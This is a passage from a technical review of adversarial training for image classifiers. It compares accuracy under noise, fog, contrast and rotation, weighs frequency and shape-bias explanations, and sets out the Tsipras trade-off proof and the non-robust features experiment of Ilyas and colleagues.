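| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | −17.7 |
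| All | 76.3% | 80.9% | +4.6 |

The gains on noise are large and consistent. On blur, there are three gains and two small losses. Averaged over corruption types and severities, the adversarially trained network is 4.6 points more accurate. Croce and colleagues use the same kind of average to rank entries on RobustBench's separate leaderboard for corruptions. The adversarially trained network would still be a poor choice for a camera that often works in fog.

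There is a geometric reason to expect gains on noise. Suppose that a network's decision boundary near an image is flat, and that Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel value causes errors at a rate μ. The distance from the image to the nearest error is then

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33 and the nearest error is 0.23 away. A typical noisy CIFAR-10 image is much farther from the original, at σ · √3072, or about 5.5. Random noise spreads over 3,072 directions and only a small part of it points towards the boundary, whereas an attacker can put the whole change in that one direction.

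Errors on noisy images and on adversarial examples both depend on an image's distance to the decision boundary, so training that pushes the boundary away should reduce both. Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and most images came close to fitting it. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, because its nearest errors were farther away than the formula predicted from its accuracy in noise.

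This seems to conflict with the ImageNet results, where adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on noisy images from 38.0% to 26.3%. In the 2018 study that produced those images, Geirhos and colleagues converted each photograph to greyscale and reduced its contrast to 30% before adding noise. The low contrast probably explains the drop, because adversarially trained networks handle it badly.

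The contrast results show roughly how much this first step lowers accuracy. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 averaged 29.25% over five contrast levels, so its five scores add up to about 146. Even if it was only guessing at the three lowest levels, its scores at 50% and 30% contrast add up to at most 127.5. If accuracy does not rise when contrast falls, its accuracy at 30% contrast is at most half of that, or 64%. The same reasoning gives the standard network at least 79% at 30% contrast. The two networks should therefore differ by at least 15 points before any noise is added, but they differ by only 11.7 points on the noise set.

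The smaller gap does not show that noise helped the adversarially trained network, because the noise scores seem to include the strongest noise levels. At those levels people were close to guessing and the networks probably were too, which would shrink the gap. But the noise set gives no reason to think that noise alone does harm. A proper test would add noise to ImageNet photographs at full contrast. Ford and colleagues could not run one in 2019 because no suitably robust ImageNet network was publicly available. Such a test would also need to account for JPEG compression. Their noise-trained ImageNet network scored 57% when they added strong noise directly, but 10% on the benchmark's published files, which have the same kind of noise but are compressed.

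Handwritten digits are an exception to the accuracy gains on noisy images. On MNIST, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 96.9% to 78.2% under Gaussian noise and from 81.4% to 27.5% when a fifth of the pixels were subject to "pepper" noise. The network appears to have learned to convert each pixel to black or white using a threshold. This cancels small pixel changes without moving the decision boundary farther from the image in every direction, so the geometric argument no longer applies.

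Robustness to one kind of noise does not always extend to another. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and its accuracy on uniform noise was close to chance. Networks trained on eight different alterations at once scored well on all eight but only 11% to 14% on the kind of noise left out of their training, compared with more than 70% for a network trained on that noise. These results make the mixed record of adversarial training less surprising, because it also trains networks on one family of alterations.

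### Rotation

ResNet-50's accuracy on the rotation set fell from 73.9% to 64.1%, but some of that loss may reflect lower accuracy on upright images. The set contains photographs at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and the published scores seem to include the upright ones. To two decimal places, the higher score is 73.91%, which matches 946 correct out of all 1,280 images. No whole number of the 960 rotated images gives that percentage.

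The rotation images are greyscale photographs from the same 16 categories as the greyscale set, so we can use the greyscale scores to estimate accuracy on the rotated images alone. The scores below assume that accuracy on the upright quarter of the rotation set is the same as on the greyscale set.

| Network | Upright, standard → adversarial | Loss | Rotated (estimate), standard → adversarial | Loss |
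|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.5% → 84.7% | 10.8 | 59.3% → 45.4% | 13.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 97.2% → 91.3% | 5.9 | 66.2% → 55.0% | 11.2 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 98.3% → 95.0% | 3.3 | 67.8% → 55.6% | 12.1 |
| XCiT-S12 | 98.9% → 96.9% | 2.0 | 75.6% → 62.0% | 13.6 |

From the top of the table to the bottom, the loss on upright images shrinks from 10.8 points to 2.0, while the loss on rotated images stays between 11 and 14. Lower accuracy on upright images therefore cannot be the main cause of the loss on rotated images in the better networks.

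*A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) measures robustness to a shift as shifted accuracy divided by ordinary accuracy, and this ratio supports the same conclusion. The standard ResNet-50's ratio on rotated images is 0.68. If the adversarially trained version had kept that ratio, it would have scored about 62% on rotated images, 4 points below the standard model instead of 11. Lower accuracy on upright images therefore accounts for roughly a third of ResNet-50's rotation loss but only about a tenth of XCiT-S12's.

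The effect of adversarial training is still easy to exaggerate, because standard networks also lose accuracy on rotated images. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues reported a 50% drop in accuracy on images rotated by 90 degrees and linked it to adversarial training. By the estimates above, though, rotation lowers the standard ResNet-50's accuracy by 31 points and the adversarially trained one's by 36.

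Small rotations give a different result. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated CIFAR-10 images by up to 30 degrees in either direction. They tested each image at one random angle and then at 31 evenly spaced angles, counting it as correct in the second test only if the network classified it correctly at every angle. They also combined rotations with shifts of up to three pixels.

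| CIFAR-10 images | Standard | Trained against ℓ∞ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92.6% | 80.2% | −12.4 |
| Random rotation | 75.4% | 62.9% | −12.5 |
| Worst rotation | 24.7% | 21.0% | −3.7 |
| Random rotation and shift | 60.9% | 58.3% | −2.6 |
| Worst rotation and shift | 2.8% | 6.0% | +3.2 |

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on randomly rotated images by almost exactly as much as on unaltered images. Under the worst rotation, both networks keep about a quarter of their ordinary accuracy. Training against pixel changes thus gave no useful protection against small rotations but did little additional harm. The extra loss on ImageNet may be specific to quarter and half turns, although the two experiments also differ in their images and networks.

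The attack method matters even more here than for pixel changes. A rotation with a shift has only three adjustable numbers, so Engstrom and colleagues could try a grid of combinations on every image. When they instead used gradients to search for the worst combination, the standard network appeared to keep 62.7% accuracy and the adversarially trained one 33.2%. The grid search cut these figures to 2.8% and 6.0%, which put the adversarially trained network ahead. Gradient searches fail because the loss rises and falls many times as an image turns, so they get stuck on a minor peak.

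Sensitivity to small rotations can also be reduced with little loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Engstrom and colleagues drew ten random rotations and shifts of each training image and trained on the one with the highest loss. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the worst rotation rose from 24.7% to 81.8%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by only 1.3 points. On ImageNet, worst-case accuracy rose from 45.0% to 61.1%, and accuracy on unaltered images stayed at 76%. Since training on worst cases does not always reduce accuracy much, the loss from ordinary adversarial training must have something to do with the particular changes it guards against.

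### Small budgets, sketches and new tasks

All the ImageNet losses above come from networks trained with a fairly large budget. The 2021 tests by Geirhos and colleagues included ResNet-50s trained at several ℓ2 budgets, with these mean accuracies over the 17 sets:

| ℓ2 budget | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 54.5% | 55.1% | 54.7% | 53.0% | 50.1% |

They concluded that stronger adversarial training makes a network more susceptible to image degradations. On average this is true for budgets of 0.5 and above, but the smallest budget scored 0.6 points higher than no adversarial training. That gain is too small to matter in practice, though accuracy on individual sets may again have changed more than the average. More training data had a much greater effect. A ResNet-50 trained on 940 million images without adversarial training averaged 67.7%, against 55.9% for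 the usual version trained on ImageNet alone.

Most of these shifts are artificial, and the results may not carry over to images that differ for natural reasons. The sketches are closest to a natural shift because they are separate drawings, not altered photographs. On 800 sketches, adversarial training lowered accuracy by less than one point each for ResNet-50 and XCiT-S12, by 2.2 points for WideResNet-50-2, and by 8.1 points for ResNet-18. All four networks lost less accuracy on sketches than on upright greyscale photographs. Taori and colleagues similarly found positive effective robustness on video frames despite lower accuracy.

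Salman and colleagues found better transfer, but they retrained at least the last layer for each new task. The networks tested on low-contrast or rotated photographs were not retrained, so their large losses don't contradict that finding. An adversarially trained network may still extract useful features from a low-contrast photograph but classify them incorrectly in its last layer. Retraining only that layer on low-contrast images would show how much of the 54-point loss is recoverable.

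## Experiments on image frequencies

Adversarial training tends to raise accuracy on noisy images and lower it on foggy and low-contrast ones. One proposed reason is that the training changes which image frequencies a network relies on. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues tested this idea in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), with experiments mostly on CIFAR-10.

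### Low and high frequencies

Any image is a sum of wave patterns, each made of parallel light and dark bands. A wave's frequency is the number of cycles, from light to dark and back, that fit across the image. In a photograph of a brown dog on a lawn, the low frequencies form the large brown patch against green, and the high frequencies form the fur and the blades of grass. Blurring the photograph removes the high frequencies. In a CIFAR-10 image, the highest-frequency wave completes 16 cycles and switches between light and dark at every pixel.

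The Fourier transform calculates the strength of each wave in an image, and these strengths make up the image's spectrum. Photographs have most of their strength at low frequencies, but networks can learn from either end of the spectrum. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered images. Accuracy exceeded 30% when the images kept only blobs of colour, and reached 50% when they kept only fine detail that people can barely see.

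To describe a corruption, they subtracted the original image from the corrupted one and measured the spectrum of the difference. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it has far more high-frequency content than a photograph. For fog and reduced contrast, the difference is mostly at low frequencies. The contrast formula shows why. At contrast level c,

new value − old value = −(1 − c) · (old value − 1/2),

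which is a faded negative of the photograph and has the same mix of frequencies.

If adversarial training makes a network rely less on high frequencies and more on low ones, noise would mostly disturb information the network doesn't use, while fog and low contrast would disturb information it needs.

### Noise at chosen frequencies

Yin and colleagues first added one wave at a time to the test images:

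altered image = X + r · v · U,

where X is the image, U is a single wave scaled to an ℓ2 length of 1, v sets the size of the change, and r is +1 or −1 at random. On CIFAR-10 they used v = 4, which changes a typical pixel value by about 32 of the 255 levels. They repeated this for every frequency and direction on 1,000 test images.

A standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. An adversarially trained network and a network trained on Gaussian noise made far fewer errors at high frequencies but slightly more at the lowest.

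The next experiment used random noise limited to one band of frequencies at a time, rescaled so that every band had the same total size. When the noise contained only waves with at most one cycle across the image, the standard network's error rate was less than half that of either the noise-trained or the adversarially trained network. With high-frequency noise, those two networks did much better than the standard one. Both experiments fit the prediction. The ImageNet version of the first experiment gave the same pattern for noise training but did not include an adversarially trained network.

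### Filters placed before the network

These experiments show that the networks differ in their sensitivity to frequencies, but not that this difference causes the accuracy losses on fog and contrast. To test this, Yin and colleagues trained networks without adversarial attacks and instead filtered some frequencies out of every image. The low-pass filter kept the lowest 225 of the 1,024 frequencies in a CIFAR-10 image, and the high-pass filter removed only the lowest 63.

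| CIFAR-10 images | Standard | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 92.4% | 93.8% | 87.3% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 74.5% | 53.7% | 82.8% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 87.7% | 47.4% | 80.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 81.9% | 88.1% | 72.6% |
| Low contrast | 82.3% | 69.2% | 78.1% | 77.0% |

The low-pass network gained accuracy on noisy and blurred images, but it lost 8 points on foggy images and 13 on low-contrast images, compared with 4 on unaltered images. Removing high frequencies is therefore enough to produce the pattern of gains and losses without adversarial training.

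The ImageNet results support the reverse prediction. Removing less than 1% of the frequencies with the high-pass filter raised accuracy from 57.2% to 64.6% on fog and from 44.5% to 49.1% on low contrast, but lowered it by 1.2 points on unaltered images. High-pass filtering did not produce similar gains on CIFAR-10. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) also found that removing low frequencies improved a ResNet-50's accuracy in light fog, by up to 40% on tasks that depend on texture. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) instead pushed a ResNet-18 towards low frequencies, and its accuracy fell from 53.8% to 52.6% on low contrast and from 70.8% to 68.8% on fog.

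The adversarially trained network in the table fits the prediction on fog but not on contrast, where it lost 5 points, compared with 9 on unaltered images. Ford and colleagues found a larger loss on the same test only because their standard network scored ten points higher than the one here, while their adversarially trained network scored the same. The size of the contrast loss on CIFAR-10 therefore depends heavily on which standard network is the baseline.

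### The fitted relation

Yin and colleagues then measured how much of each corruption lies at high frequencies:

high-frequency share = ‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²,

where C(X) is the corrupted image and H is a filter that keeps only high frequencies. They averaged this share over the test images and all five severities. For each network, they plotted the change in accuracy relative to the standard network against this share and fitted a straight line.

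The line slopes upwards for adversarial training, noise training and the low-pass filter, so these methods tend to help more when a corruption has a larger high-frequency share. It slopes downwards for the high-pass filter. These are general trends, which the researchers considered strongest for high-frequency corruptions.

One method, AutoAugment, improved accuracy on nearly all the corruptions. It trains a network on a varied mix of image transformations, and the researchers removed brightness and contrast changes from that mix. The trained network scored 94.6% on fog, 95.3% on low contrast and 96.9% on unaltered images. A network can therefore become more accurate on noisy images without losing accuracy on fog or low contrast. But AutoAugment does not train against attacks, so these results do not show that an adversarially trained network could do the same.

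### Training on fog-like noise

Frequencies are not the whole explanation. Yin and colleagues created noise whose typical strength at every frequency matched that of the fog corruption, but training on this noise lowered accuracy at every severity of fog.

| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 96.06% | 94.84% | 93.95% | 90.72% | 74.29% |
| Training on fog-like noise | 90.90% | 87.26% | 81.20% | 71.75% | 46.26% |

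The training made the network more robust to single low-frequency waves, but the network still lost 28 points in the most severe fog. The researchers suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because photographs carry so much of their information at low frequencies. Fog also reduces the contrast of the scene behind it, which may be another reason. Noise only adds a pattern, so training on it gives a network no practice with faint objects.

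### Low frequencies and robustness to attacks

A preference for low frequencies explains little of the robustness that adversarial training provides. Yin and colleagues found that attacks on a standard network spread their changes evenly over all frequencies, while attacks on an adversarially trained network concentrate on low ones. They expected defences based on image compression to fail, because filtering out high frequencies would leave an attacker plenty of low-frequency changes to use.

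Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested the link directly in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They started with networks trained to match recordings of human brain activity, a form of training that makes networks somewhat more robust to attacks. Across these networks and their controls, robustness correlated with reliance on the lowest frequencies (rank correlation 0.87) and more strongly with reliance on a middle band (0.98).

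The researchers then trained new networks to prefer one band. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they randomly shifted the waves outside that band so that those frequencies no longer carried useful information. Networks trained to prefer low frequencies became at most modestly more robust, although their frequency use changed much more than that of the brain-guided networks. Networks trained to prefer the middle band became less robust, despite the correlation of 0.98. Shao and colleagues concluded that the change in frequency use is probably a by-product of whatever makes the brain-guided networks robust. They did not study adversarially trained networks, but their results are a reason not to infer a cause from a network's frequency profile.

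### Differences between training and test spectra

Gavrikov and colleagues propose a different frequency-based explanation for why adversarial training lowers accuracy on altered ImageNet photographs. Attacks within the budget barely change an image's spectrum, so adversarial training amounts to extra training on images with an ordinary spectrum. This could harm accuracy on images with an unusual one.

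To test this, they compared each set of altered images with ordinary photographs. They took the logarithm of the strength of each wave, added up the values at each frequency regardless of direction, and scaled the resulting curves to the same area. Eight sets differed clearly from ordinary photographs: low contrast, rotation, uniform noise, high-pass and low-pass filtering, edge drawings, equalised frequency strengths, and shifted phases. Five were similar: the three kinds of local scrambling, opposite colours, and conflicting shape and texture.

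The account predicts that accuracy will fall on the first eight sets but not on the other five. ResNet-50, trained against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255, fits this prediction on ten of the thirteen. The exceptions are edge drawings and shifted phases, where its accuracy rose, and opposite colours, where it fell. The transformer XCiT-S12 also fits on ten, but predicting a fall on every set would have been right on eleven. The norm matters too. With ℓ2 training, ResNet-50's accuracy on low-pass images rose from 39.0% to 40.3%, although their spectrum is unusual. Gavrikov and colleagues acknowledge that the account does not explain why painting styles became easier for convolutional networks and harder for transformers.

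The account has a more basic problem with rotation, because the spectrum cannot explain why a quarter or half turn itself lowers accuracy. Turning a square image this way rotates its waves by the same angle, so their sum over all directions stays the same. Any difference in the measured spectrum must come from something else, such as the conversion of these photographs to greyscale.

Low contrast raises a similar difficulty. Reducing contrast multiplies every wave by the same factor and leaves only the average brightness unchanged, so the balance between coarse and fine detail stays the same. Taking logarithms turns this factor into a subtraction, which can change the shape of the curve after rescaling. Part of the measured difference may therefore come from the calculation. Reducing contrast also weakens fine detail by the same proportion as coarse detail, which complicates calling it a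 low-frequency corruption.

### Faint edges as a rival explanation

The loss of accuracy on low-contrast images may instead come from faint edges, which adversarial training may teach a network to ignore. At 10% contrast, an edge of 40 levels shrinks to 4, which is within an attack budget of 4/255.

This is a hypothesis, but several findings support parts of it. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) shows examples in which changes within a fixed budget alter the true class of low-contrast images but not of high-contrast ones. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) found that networks trained to withstand small changes more often miss changes that alter what an image shows. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), this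 failure grew with the ℓ∞ training budget. The last two studies did not test contrast.

The hypothesis also predicts that a larger budget will reduce accuracy more on low-contrast images. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 at a range of ℓ2 budgets. These are some of the accuracies on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over five severities.

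| ℓ2 budget | Low contrast | Fog | Changed brightness | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 76.4% | 88.5% | 93.3% | 47.1% |
| 0.01 | 72.3% | 86.7% | 93.2% | 59.6% |
| 0.05 | 65.9% | 80.8% | 93.0% | 76.0% |
| 0.1 | 63.5% | 77.5% | 92.0% | 83.4% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 61.5% | 85.4% | 83.8% |
| 1 | 44.0% | 54.1% | 79.0% | 78.4% |

Accuracy on low contrast and fog fell with every increase in the budget. At 0.1, the budget with the best average over all corruptions, the network lost 12.9 points on low contrast but only 1.3 on changed brightness. On ImageNet, *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) likewise found that ℓ∞ adversarial training reduced accuracy most on fog and contrast.

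The result at the smallest budget is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the hypothesis, in which a network ignores only what an attacker could have erased. A budget of 0.01 lets the attacker change every value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.05 of a level. Erasing an edge just 2 levels high and four pixels long, in all three colours, would take about twice that budget. Yet at this budget, accuracy on low contrast had already fallen by 4.1 points. A single training run could produce part of that drop by chance, but the drop would also be explained by a looser version of the hypothesis, in which adversarial training gradually weakens a network's response to all faint variations.

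Another result from Kireev and colleagues fits this looser version. They trained a network with gradient regularisation, which penalises sensitivity to small changes without using an attack. It scored 68.1% on low-contrast images, 8.3 points below standard training. The drop in accuracy from training on fog-like noise also fits, since any strong noise makes faint edges unreliable. But the hypothesis does not explain the drop on rotated images, whose edges are as strong as before.

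### Texture and shape

The frequency experiments parallel research on texture and shape. Texture consists largely of fine detail, while an object's overall shape depends on lower frequencies. A network that relies less on fine detail might therefore depend more on shape.

Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this by damaging either the texture or the shapes in test photographs. They trained ResNet-18s on several image collections, including Caltech-256, which has 257 categories. They destroyed texture by repainting the photographs in the style of random paintings, or by pushing every pixel value towards black or white. They destroyed shapes by cutting the photographs into square patches and shuffling them.

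Adversarially trained networks are less accurate on unaltered images, so the researchers included as a control an underfitted network that was trained without attacks and had similarly low accuracy on those images. They also scored each network only on images it had classified correctly before they were altered. The results below are for Caltech-256, with an ℓ∞ training budget of 8/255.

| Test images | Standard | Underfitted | Adversarial |
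|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered (all images) | 83.3% | 69.0% | 66.4% |
| Painting styles | 16.8% | 9.8% | 19.8% |
| Almost pure black or white values | 20.0% | 23.1% | 51.9% |
| Shuffled, 2 × 2 patches | 84.8% | 75.6% | 58.1% |
| Shuffled, 4 × 4 patches | 51.5% | 33.4% | 20.1% |
| Shuffled, 8 × 8 patches | 10.8% | 6.0% | 7.7% |

The adversarially trained network did better on images with damaged texture and worse on images with damaged shape, except when the patches were smallest. The underfitted network did not show the same pattern, so lower clean accuracy does not explain it. The adversarially trained network's advantage on painting styles is small here but larger on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, where it scored 18.8% against 7.3%.

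The difference was even clearer in a frequency test. An adversarially trained network classified 71.1% of the images correctly when only low frequencies were left, compared with 15.8% for a standard network. When only high frequencies were left, the adversarially trained network scored 3.6% and the standard network 16.5%.

Zhang and Zhu also ran their pixel adjustment in reverse, which moves values towards mid-grey and so resembles a reduction in contrast. The formula is

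new value = 1/2 + sign(2v − 1) · |2v − 1|^(2/p) / 2,

where v is the old value between 0 and 1 and p is the saturation level. At p = 2 nothing changes. At p = 0.5, the standard network scored 57.5% on Caltech-256 and the adversarially trained one 53.5%. At p = 0.25, the adversarially trained network was slightly ahead, with 32.8% against 28.6%. They concluded that all their networks suffered to a similar degree.

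Although the faint-edge hypothesis predicts a much larger loss for the adversarially trained network, this result is only weak evidence against it, because the adjustment does not shrink all differences equally. At p = 0.25, a value of 0.6 moves almost exactly to 0.5, while 0.9 moves only to 0.58. Differences near mid-grey practically vanish, so a standard network cannot use them either, whereas an ordinary contrast reduction leaves them faint but present.

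Reliance on shape might explain part of the accuracy lost on unaltered photographs, where texture is a useful clue. It is a poor explanation for the accuracy lost on low-contrast images, because lowering the contrast preserves both the shape and the pattern of the texture.

### Biases across 48 networks

If a preference for shape or for certain frequencies determined how well networks cope with new images, it should predict their accuracy whatever the training method. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested this on 48 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. The training methods included adversarial training at many budgets, several kinds of data augmentation, and training without labels. Because the networks all had the same architecture, architectural differences could not produce a false correlation.

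They measured each network's shape bias on images with conflicting shape and texture. This score is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either shape or texture. A score of 1 means the network always follows shape, and people score about 0.96. For the frequency biases, they divided accuracy on images with only low or only high frequencies by clean accuracy. They then correlated these scores with accuracy on ordinary photographs, corrupted or unusually difficult photographs, sketches and other artwork, and adversarial examples.

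No bias predicted all four. A higher shape bias went with lower accuracy on ordinary photographs, which fits the idea that texture helps in classifying them. A stronger low-frequency bias went with greater robustness to attacks but had no meaningful correlation with the other three. A stronger high-frequency bias went with higher accuracy on everything except adversarial examples, though the gains levelled off. Even the network with the strongest high-frequency bias classified only 9% of images correctly from high frequencies alone, so using even a little fine detail seems to help a lot.

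The adversarially trained networks followed different trends from the others. Their accuracy on both ordinary and corrupted photographs fell as their low-frequency bias increased. On artwork and adversarial examples, their accuracy rose with shape bias, peaked at a shape bias of about 0.5, and then declined. But these networks shared almost all their training settings and differed mainly in the norm and the budget. A larger budget changes both the biases and the accuracy, so the correlations cannot show that one causes the other. Gavrikov and Keuper say they cannot use their collection of networks to prove or rule out a causal link.

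Shape bias and frequency bias are also less closely related than the usual account implies. The correlation between shape bias and low-frequency bias was 0.66, with clear exceptions. A network trained on images in painting styles had a shape bias of 0.81, far above the ordinary ResNet-50's 0.21, but its low-frequency bias was lower, at 0.56 compared with 0.63.

### Training that imitates visual development

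Other training methods can also increase a network's reliance on shape. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on images that gradually improve in quality, much as human vision does between birth and age 25. The early images are blurred, nearly colourless and low in detail, and later ones are sharper and more colourful.

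The third change imitates the development of contrast sensitivity. For each image, the method calculates its spectrum and deletes every wave whose strength falls below a threshold:

threshold = P · β · (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1),

where P is the strength of the image's strongest wave, t is the simulated age in months, and C is the contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants β and λ set the initial threshold and how quickly it falls. Early in training, the network sees only the strongest waves, whatever their frequency.

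A ResNet-50 trained in the standard way on 1.5 million photographs had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. One version of the developmental method raised the shape bias to 0.70 and the accuracy to 65.0%. Another version reached a shape bias of 0.83, but its accuracy was 4.3 points lower. Relying more on shape therefore does not have to reduce accuracy, at least up to a point.

Of the three changes, contrast sensitivity had the largest effect. In a comparison on a smaller collection, it alone raised the shape bias from 0.34 to 0.73, while blur alone raised it to 0.41 and all three together raised it to 0.85. Blur removes high frequencies much more selectively than contrast sensitivity does, so this is further evidence that shape bias is not simply a preference for low frequencies. Training on the same images in random order produced less reliance on shape.

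The developmental method also increased robustness to attacks. Under the strongest PGD attack in the study, accuracy rose from 11% with standard training to 39%. The attack seems to have been fairly weak, because standard networks usually fall to almost zero under PGD at the usual budgets. The researchers did not report AutoAttack results, so the figures are not comparable with those on RobustBench.

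Lu and colleagues also compared their developmental method with adversarial training at ℓ∞ budgets up to 4/255. The adversarially trained networks did well against attacks similar to those they were trained on. The developmental method was usually better on noise, blur, bad weather and poor image quality, with about twice the accuracy under severe impulse noise. Adversarial training also took 4.62 times as much computing time. The developmental method is therefore a promising alternative where everyday image damage matters more than deliberate attacks.

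The comparison did not include reduced contrast, the change that hurts adversarially trained networks most. Results from a related method, *FastDINOv2* (2025), give some reason for optimism. It trains networks on low-frequency images first and full-resolution ones later, which made them more robust to low-frequency corruptions such as fog and reduced contrast. Both methods restore the missing detail later in training, whereas adversarial training penalises sensitivity to small changes throughout.

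## Proofs that the data can force the trade-off

The experiments on frequencies and texture compared existing networks, so they don't show whether a better training method would avoid the loss of accuracy. A proof can settle this for a simplified task because it covers every possible decision rule, including rules nobody has found. Tsipras and colleagues designed a task in which any rule with very high clean accuracy must have low robust accuracy. Their critics accept the proof but doubt that photographs resemble the task.

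### One strong feature and many weak ones

The task has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each example is a list of d + 1 numbers:

- The first number is the strong feature. It equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- The other d numbers are the weak features. Each comes independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

When p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, a rule that follows the strong feature is right 95% of the time, while one that follows the sign of a single weak feature is right 51.2% of the time.

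The weak features become powerful when a rule averages them. Averaging keeps the mean at ηy but shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 1/√d, or 0.01. The average then typically lies three standard deviations from zero, on the correct side, so

clean accuracy = Φ(η√d) = Φ(3) = 99.87%,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Now give an attacker an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 2η = 0.06. Subtracting 2ηy from every weak feature moves each mean from ηy to −ηy, and the average ends up three standard deviations on the wrong side:

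robust accuracy = Φ((η − ε)√d) = Φ(−3) = 0.13%.

A shift of 0.06 is tiny compared with the random variation in one weak feature. But most of the random variation cancels in the average, while the 10,000 shifts all go in the same direction. A shift this small can't reverse the sign of the strong feature, which would take a change of more than 1.

| Decision rule | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
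|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% |
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Most accurate combination of both | 99.95% | 0.6% |

Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, for linear classifiers and a slightly larger η of at least 4/√d, standard training on this task produces a rule with more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Under the same conditions, adversarial training gives every weak feature a weight of zero, and its clean and robust accuracy are both p. Adversarial training finds the strong feature as it should, so the lower clean accuracy is not a failure of the training method.

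### The bound on every rule

The theorem applies to any decision rule, linear or not. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then against a budget of 2η or more

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A rule with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the bound is 95%, which a rule using only the strong feature achieves.

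The proof uses cases in which the two kinds of feature conflict. Suppose the strong feature is +1 and the weak features follow the distribution for class −1. In clean data this happens only when the strong feature is wrong, so the correct answer is −1. Under attack it happens when the strong feature is right and the attacker has reversed the weak ones, so the correct answer is +1. No rule can tell the two situations apart, because the numbers look the same in both.

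Let u be the probability that a rule follows the strong feature in a conflict, and v the probability that it contradicts both kinds of feature when they agree. Then

clean error = (1 − p)u + pv,

robust accuracy = pu + (1 − p)v.

Multiplying the clean error by p/(1 − p) gives pu + p²v/(1 − p). Since p is at least 1/2, this is never smaller than the robust accuracy, which proves the bound.

More data or a larger network cannot remove the trade-off, because the bound applies even to the best rule for the full distribution. The bound assumes that the strong feature alone leaves unavoidable errors, that the weak features together can correct them, and that the budget is large enough to reverse the weak features. If p were 1, the strong feature alone would be perfectly accurate and robust.

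The proof does not show that photographs meet these conditions. Tsipras and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in a linear classifier that separates handwritten 5s from 7s. Standard training gave weight even to pixels very weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training ignored every pixel whose correlation fell below a threshold that depended on the budget. Standard training on only a few strongly correlated pixels produced a classifier even more robust than the adversarially trained one. The proof's model therefore describes this simple case well, but a linear classifier of digits is very different from a deep network for photographs.

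### Non-robust features in photographs

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the equivalent of weak features in real images. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) > 0,

and robust if it stays useful under the worst permitted change:

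average of [ the minimum over δ in S of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A useful but non-robust feature has a positive first average and a negative second average. In the task above, these averages for a weak feature are about η and about η − 2η = −η.

Their key experiment tested whether a network can learn to classify photographs from such features alone:

1. They trained a standard network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image they picked a target class at random and changed the image slightly, until the network assigned it to that class.
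3. They relabelled the changed image with the target class. To a person, the result might look like an ordinary dog with the label "truck".
4. They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

The new network scored 63.3%. A network trained on the original images scored 95.3%, and guessing would score 10%. The small changes were almost the only link between the training images and their labels, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in real trucks.

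One alternative explanation is that the changes slightly strengthened visible features of the target class. Ilyas and colleagues cite a follow-up analysis by Gabriel Goh, which found that this could explain a small part of the accuracy. A second version of the experiment controls for this by giving every class a fixed target, so that all dogs might be labeled as cats. A network that relied on visible features would then call real dogs cats. The network trained on these images still scored 43.7%. On a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, random targets gave 87.9% and fixed targets gave 64.4%, compared with 96.6% for the original images.

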